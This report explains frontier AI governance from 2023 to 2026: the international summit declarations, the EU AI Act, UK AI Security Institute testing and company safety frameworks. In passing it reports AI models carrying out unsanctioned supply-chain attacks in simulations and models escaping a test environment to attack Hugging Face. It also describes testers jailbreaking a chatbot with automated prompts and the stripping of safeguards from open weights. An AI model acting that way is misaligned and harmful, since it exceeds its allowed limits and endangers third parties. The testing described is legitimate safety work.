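# International AI summit declarations and proposals for regulating frontier AI in Europe and the UK

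## Frontier AI, model weights and the ways governments can set rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government used the term for the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model then, but by September 2026 the company's most powerful model was GPT-6 Astra. Governments have met three more times since Bletchley, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each meeting has produced a text with no legal force. The European Union has passed a binding law, the AI Act, which covers frontier models among much else. The United Kingdom promised its own law but has not passed one, and is now concentrating on an international agreement.

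### Models, weights and compute

The AI Act uses a broader term than frontier AI, "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The model behind ChatGPT qualifies because it can draft letters, write software and translate, while a program that only looks for tumours in X-rays does not. The term covers every frontier model, but most of the models it covers are far less advanced.

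A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learns in training. R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights, and the files fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. They can also change how it behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

R1 is an open-weight model because DeepSeek let anyone download its weights. OpenAI announced a comparable model at about the same time, but it is closed because OpenAI kept the weights and outsiders could use the model only through a service. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this comparison in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They warn against calling open-weight models "open-source". Developers often publish the weights but withhold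 the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Licences also restrict use less than they appear to. Meta's licence ruled out military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights used at each step by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. DeepSeek reports that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the 10^25 at which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. The measure suits lawmakers because a developer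 can calculate it before anyone has used the model.

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, though. Finding out requires an evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or how well its safeguards hold. In September 2026, for instance, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI's other tests cover help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

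### What a government can take back

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls. If officials learn that the model gives usable help to someone making a pathogen, the developer can add a filter, retrain the model, cut off certain customers or shut the model down, and the change reaches every user at once. The government has to persuade or compel only one company and perhaps one or two cloud partners.

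The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies run on other people's machines with no connection to the developer, nobody has to install the new version, and nobody has a list of who holds the old one. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune away its safeguards at little cost. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. A government could still put pressure on the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that rent out hardware, which would make a model harder to find and run but would not recall existing copies.

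Governments have most of their leverage over an open-weight model before its release. They can still act after a closed model is released, because its developer can shut it off. But if someone steals the closed model's weights, everyone is in the same position as with an open-weight model. The developer may also refuse to shut the model off, and what happens then depends on the kind of rule the government has in place.

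### From declaration to treaty

A summit declaration has the least force. It commits the governments that sign it politically but not legally, and it places no duty on companies. A government that ignores one can expect only criticism. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, whose text refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. At the same summit, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, repeated that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing the declaration did not legally conflict with that position, and Kratsios evidently saw no conflict either.

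Company pledges have the advantage of coming from the people who control the models, but the only sanction for breaking them is publicity. In 2024 a committee of British MPs reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name the companies. Pledges can also be worded so loosely that a company can hardly break them. Meta released its most advanced models of early 2025 with open weights and did not publish an assessment against its own safety framework, but Özcan and colleagues note that the framework did not promise one.

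A code of practice gets its force from the law behind it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. A provider (the AI Act's term for whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market) can sign the code and follow it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Departing from the code is therefore not an offence in itself, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask whether the provider is meeting its duties.

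A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. The AI Act, an EU regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states and covers American and Chinese providers as soon as they place a model on the EU market. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall is unlikely to work fully once the weights are public. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain has no similar law for frontier AI. The closest equivalent identified in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), is a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used it by October 2026.

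Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It affects companies through the domestic laws that those states pass to carry it out. The only binding AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for frontier models. The Council opened it for signature on 5 September 2024 (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*), and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

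The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists Canada, Israel and Japan as signatories but shows no ratification by them. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention has no court or fines of its own. The parties report to a joint conference and settle disputes by negotiation. Frontier developers therefore have much more reason to worry about the AI Act, even though a treaty may rank highest in legal form.

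### The institutions and the companies

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend them and must agree on a final text. The Commission enforces some of these laws itself, and its AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The same institutions can amend a law after passing it, as they have done to the AI Act with a package known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the package's changes included adding a ninth banned practice to the original eight, aimed at systems that produce non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material. These bans apply to uses of AI, regardless of who made the model.

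Britain has had three prime ministers in the period. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, called the Bletchley summit and founded AISI. Keir Starmer's Labour Party beat him in July 2024 with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rough records a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, but no such law since. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 without a general election, after 379 of Labour's 403 MPs nominated him, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). He therefore governs with the majority that Labour won on Starmer's manifesto.

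Burnham has treated AI as a matter for the centre of government and for diplomacy. Within days he broke up the science and technology department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). In September he said that Britain would seek global AI rules through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026). The summit is due in Manchester in November 2027, though Barker suspects that the timetable could shift dramatically (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). On 30 November 2026 Burnham named the hoped-for agreement the Manchester Compact (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A domestic AI law is a lower priority (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

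The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace had surprised "even them". AISI began as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name on 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its director in September 2026 was Henry de Zoete. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to him to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was not confirmed until that week.

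The institute tests models before and after release but has no power to stop a release. Ministers set this limit from the start, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which states that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) compares the institute's work to crash-testing a car. The comparison fits the testing better than the consequences, because a regulator can bar a failing car from the road.

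Even AISI's testing depends on the goodwill of developers. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote in July 2026 that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times was reporting by September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the report was raised with Burnham in Parliament. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

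OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind all sent representatives to a Commons hearing on 13 October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). All four are American or have an American parent, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. France's Mistral is the best-known developer with roots in the EU. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the leading models, open and closed, come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. The EU requires foreign developers to follow its rules as a condition of selling in its market. Britain has a smaller market to bargain with, and Cavanaugh and Singer think it unclear whether, and on what terms,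 the country will keep its access to the most advanced systems.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- November 2023: The first summit ends in the Bletchley Declaration, and Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: Developers sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- July 2024: Labour wins the UK general election, and Starmer becomes prime minister.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
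- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 2 February 2025: The AI Act's first eight bans begin to apply.
- 10–11 February 2025: The Paris summit ends in a statement that the US and the UK do not sign.
- 14 February 2025: The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- 10 July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
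- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- February 2026: The New Delhi summit ends in a declaration that the US does sign.
- 15 May 2026: The EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- 20 July 2026: Burnham replaces Starmer as prime minister.
- 22 July 2026: The UK government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.
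- 23 September 2026: News breaks of Burnham's plan to seek global AI rules through the G20.
- 14 October 2026: A Commons committee announces a long-term inquiry into AI safety and governance.
- 18 November 2026: The committee's first report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact.
- December 2026: The AI Act's ninth ban takes effect.
- 2 December 2026: Business Quarter reports that the UK will put international agreement before a dedicated AI law.

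## The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023

Rishi Sunak made the case for the summit a week before it opened, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies building it, which also had reasons to race each other. He did not propose a law, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible rules for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he wanted governments to learn to test the models themselves and to agree on the dangers. Although he was in no hurry to regulate, he had talked that summer of making Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*.

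About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 40 companies and industry bodies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Tencent, and 46 universities, research institutes and civil society groups. The governments were a more mixed group than usual. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, three groups that were already working on AI policy. The nine included China, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

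### China's signature

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised him for inviting China. He replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) explains why the timing was awkward. On 17 October the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Two weeks later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the opening stage with China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations had the right to develop AI, an apparent criticism of the chip restrictions. The US and China both signed the declaration that day.

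The experts Henshall interviewed disagreed about how much China's signature mattered. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought China's presence was essential because it was one of the two main countries developing frontier models. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on nuclear non-proliferation in 1968 despite their bad relations. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security thought cooperation was unlikely, and suggested that joining the safety discussion might simply give Beijing time to work on its own AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community since Bletchley. This slightly supports Trager's case, although some prominent Chinese scientists had called for tighter rules before the summit.

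China also agreed to less than the other major powers did. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that Wu attended a meeting on the second day, but that Britain left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and out of the group photograph. China had signed the Declaration, which described the problem and promised cooperation in general terms, but it did not back that day's more practical agreement on testing models. Its ministry declined to explain why.

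### What the signatories agreed and what they undertook

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems with capabilities that could cause harm. A specialised biology program might therefore count, although *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (UK government, 2023), written for the summit, left out narrow systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

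The definition contains no compute figure or list of dangerous abilities, so nobody can use it to determine whether a particular model is covered. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models ungoverned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was responding to an industry definition that covered only models that exceed the best existing ones. The declaration's words "match or exceed" include the best existing models, which partly answers his complaint, but the threshold still rises as the best models improve.

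The Bletchley Declaration traces the risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning that a model behaves in ways people did not intend. The signatories worry mainly about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the possibility that frontier AI will amplify disinformation. They accept that these models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that nobody can predict their abilities well. They also call bias, privacy, fairness and similar concerns critically important, but the agenda at the end of the text covers only frontier risk.

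The Bletchley Declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluation. It only encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, and no government undertook to require this.

The declaration contains fewer commitments than statements of agreement, and they are weaker. The signatories resolve to keep cooperating on frontier risks, bring in more countries, support an international network of safety research and continue a global dialogue. They plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, including evaluation metrics, testing tools and public research capacity, while recognising that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Countries with strict AI laws and countries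 with none can therefore both claim to comply. The text sets no budget and creates no body to check on progress. The only date it gives is 2024, when the signatories "look forward to meeting again". They met in Seoul that May.

The declaration does not mention open-weight models, though delegates argued about them. The UK government recorded that some saw particular safety risks in open release, while others saw benefits for innovation and transparency, including in safety research. CSIS noticed general scepticism about open models at the summit, nearly all of it aimed at Meta's Llama 2. Supporters of openness published an open letter the same week. Wu defended open release from the stage, so a sentence against it in the declaration would probably have put China's signature at risk.

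### Testing models before release

On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a plan for testing AI models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. His government's summary of the summit went further, describing an agreement to "state-led testing".

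The plan itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker than either description. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing and to share results where they safely can. Developers accept a responsibility to test their own models, but they do not promise in the plan to hand any over. That promise appears in the summit summary, where the UK government welcomed companies' commitments to let the new British institute test their models before deployment. The government did not say how early the institute would get a model, for how long or with what level of access.

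The plan also gives each government a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most frontier models come from American companies, so this wording gives the US government the first claim to test them. Britain could rely only on a line preserving the responsibilities of governments wherever a model is deployed. This made little difference in 2023, when the two governments were founding their safety institutes side by side, but it did matter in 2026.

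According to the UK government, some participants wanted to go further. They suggested presuming models dangerous until proven safe, testing them early in training, and setting limits on how often a system could fail or surprise its users. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

In the first public check on the companies' promises, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to open up their models had not yet given the AI Security Institute access before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The article does not name the three. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, a spokesperson said that the newest ones, made in Seoul, "speak for themselves". The institute wrote in May that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement"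 from the leading companies. Both accounts can be true, since the institute could have tested one model without having access to those of the other three developers.

Access improved in 2025, but unevenly. Google DeepMind did not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it in March, although a spokesperson told Time that the company did share the model. The institute did test GPT-5 before release. It found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article by a Google Public Policy Fellow at an American think tank. By then the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models and had agreements for early access with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

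The testers attack a model from the outside. The Star describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds to the company, which tries to fix them. Its researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their models, so it is easier for them to show that a safeguard fails than to explain why. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos only six days after the company announced the model.

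The arrangement nearly broke down that September. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the model. Within weeks, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. A likely reason emerged on 11 October, when The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British, but had since dropped the request (carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

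American officials had meanwhile strengthened their own access. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, along with renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. By autumn 2026, however, the institute needed the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies to continue this work.

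### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The summit countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) limits Bengio's team to summarising existing research and identifying where more is needed, without producing new research or making policy recommendations. Experts nominated by the participating countries would advise the writers. Governments have more control over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

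An interim version appeared in May 2024, with representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN taking part. According to the AI Security Institute, which runs the report's secretariat, it covered the risks of general-purpose AI, technical methods for assessing and reducing them, and points of scientific disagreement. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society such as job losses. A second edition updated the evidence in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

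Governments use the report mainly as a shared briefing. It gives ministers and officials the same summary of the evidence before a summit, and they can draw on it when they write policy at home, but no government has to respond to its findings. The ban on recommendations probably made it easier for rival powers to support the project. It also means that a minister deciding whether to restrict open-weight models, for example, will find evidence on each side but no recommendation.

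### The dispute over the agenda

In a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, imagined an elderly man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" More than 100 organisations had already complained to Sunak that the summit focused too much on speculative risks and too little on present harms. Their open letter, announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), also accused the government of sidelining the workers and communities most affected by AI.

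In guidance also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers had argued that national governments and bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses, while misuse of frontier models and loss of control over them urgently needed an international conversation. Later events have supported their choice of topics. CEPA reports that in 2026 OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped from a closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. But the organisers were relying on others to deal with the everyday harms. They cited a policy paper on AI regulation as Britain's contribution, and six months after the summit the country still had no new legislation.

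The guest list caused as much resentment. CSIS reports that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit had no invitation and met at the British Library instead. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) quotes Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, as saying that the venue was small and that he wanted a tightly focused discussion among about 100 people. The government also held four preparatory events with outside bodies, including the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and invited some well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. But the size of the venue does not explain the choice of guests. The official list included Palantir, Salesforce and Sony but no trade unions, and the summit could surely have made room for one.

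Other critics objected that the summit created no binding duties. IT Pro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* cited "a clear lack of steps for regulating the technology". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute criticised Sunak's reason for waiting to regulate. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", given how much research had already been done to explain it and map its risks.

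Sunak had a point that detailed safety standards would have been hard to write in 2023, when the tests were so new. His argument is weaker against a simple duty to let the institute examine a model before release. Parliament could have written that duty without knowing what the tests would find, and Anthropic could not then have decided alone to launch Mythos 5.1 in Britain without the institute testing it.

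## The Seoul commitments of May 2024 and whether they were kept

At Bletchley the companies had accepted responsibility for testing their own models but had not promised to act on the results. Six months later, on 21 and 22 May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul. At that summit, sixteen companies promised to set in advance the level of risk they considered unacceptable, and not to build or release a model that exceeded it. Governments made their own commitments in separate texts.

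### The summit's texts

On 21 May the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. The Bletchley agenda had covered only frontier risk, but these leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They took on no new duties over frontier models, and in the text they only "note" the companies' promises (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

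An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. In it, the same leaders express a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of these institutes.

On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which contains the governments' own commitment on risk thresholds. The signatories included India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China sent officials but is not on the list of signatories in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

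The companies' text is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), which is easily confused with it, is a vaguer document from the next day. In it, technology companies acknowledge their role in fostering the industry and supporting social progress.

### What the companies promised

The commitments cover only frontier models, which they define in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company measures severe risks, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight commitments, grouped under their three outcomes.

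Under Outcome 1, companies identify, assess and manage risks:

- I. They assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider the results of outside evaluators and governments, again as appropriate.
- II. They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, check how close a model is to them, and explain how they chose them.
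- III. They describe how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
- IV. They describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and go on only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it.
- V. They keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Under Outcome 2, they are accountable:

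- VI. They follow commitments I to V, and assign the roles, responsibilities and resources to do so.

Under Outcome 3, they are open with outsiders:

- VII. They publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
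- VIII. They explain how, if at all, governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and frameworks.

The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as hiring people to attack their models and reporting publicly what the models can and cannot do.

### The promise to stop

Commitment IV ends with the strongest promise in any of the summit texts. The companies undertake "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. How much this restricts each company depends on where it sets its thresholds.

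METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects examples. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

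The comparison with 2021 gives OpenAI a baseline that does not move when rivals release new models. OpenAI can still adjust its safeguard requirements under its framework if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Meta instead considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This is a test of marginal risk, the extra risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Meta's approach is reasonable because withholding something that everyone already has protects nobody. But if every company reasons this way, the industry as a whole can gradually reach a level of risk that no single company would have accepted alone.

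Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and judges the remaining risk. Governments have a say only "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains why. A note at the end of the commitments sets one limit on this freedom: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The commitments mention model weights only in connection with theft and do not address open release. In practice, the promise to stop is stricter for open-weight developers, because they cannot correct a misjudged risk after release.

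### Who signed, and who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul. The UK government added four more on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The last column of this table follows METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of late 2025.

| Company | Home | Open-weight models | Safety framework |
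|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | None among its main models | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | None | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Command | Yes |
| G42 | UAE | Jais | Yes |
| Google | US | Gemma (Gemini is closed) | Yes |
| IBM | US | Granite | Only a summary of existing practices |
| Inflection AI | US | None | No |
| Meta | US | Llama | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Phi | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | Many, including Mixtral | No |
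| Naver | South Korea | HyperCLOVA X SEED | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss (its main GPT models are closed) | Yes |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None among its main models | Only for AI on its devices |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Falcon | No |
| xAI | US | Older Grok models | Yes |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM | No |
| Nvidia (added 2025) | US | Nemotron | Yes |
| Magic (added 2025) | US | None | Yes |
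| MiniMax (added 2025) | China | MiniMax-M1 and others | No |
| 01.AI (added 2025) | China | Yi | No |

Fifteen of the twenty signatories have released open weights of some kind. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the most important open-weight developers, have not signed.

On 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, METR posted a list of published frameworks that named Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. At least half of the original sixteen signatories had therefore met the deadline. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks.

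*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour their commitment. That is a little harsh on IBM and Samsung, which both published documents, though neither document is a framework for severe risks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the deadline, but Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and both had a framework by the end of the year.

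Mistral and Zhipu had still not published a full safety framework by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, told both companies to do so in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card based on evidence up to 3 June. EU law now requires a safety framework for the most capable models on the EU market.

Five of the six signatories with nothing comparable release open weights, Inflection being the exception. This is a concern because open-weight developers have the greatest need to settle their thresholds before release, and not all of their models are far behind. The AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performs about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

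### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 judgements. The criteria draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the study's ideal framework, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets paired, measurable indicators for a model's abilities and its safeguards. If the abilities reach a given level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company pauses.

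Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to the limits of the science. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

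The study measures what companies wrote down, not what they do, and it gives more credit for having a commitment than for the commitment's quality. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the work its criteria come from. Those criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score 20 per cent and still have kept its Seoul commitments.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. An outsider cannot tell whether a company has breached such a threshold, although the companies had said in Seoul that this should be possible.

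METR made a simpler check of whether each framework contains a given element. In December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies set both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this count, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had written both parts of the promise to stop into their own rules.

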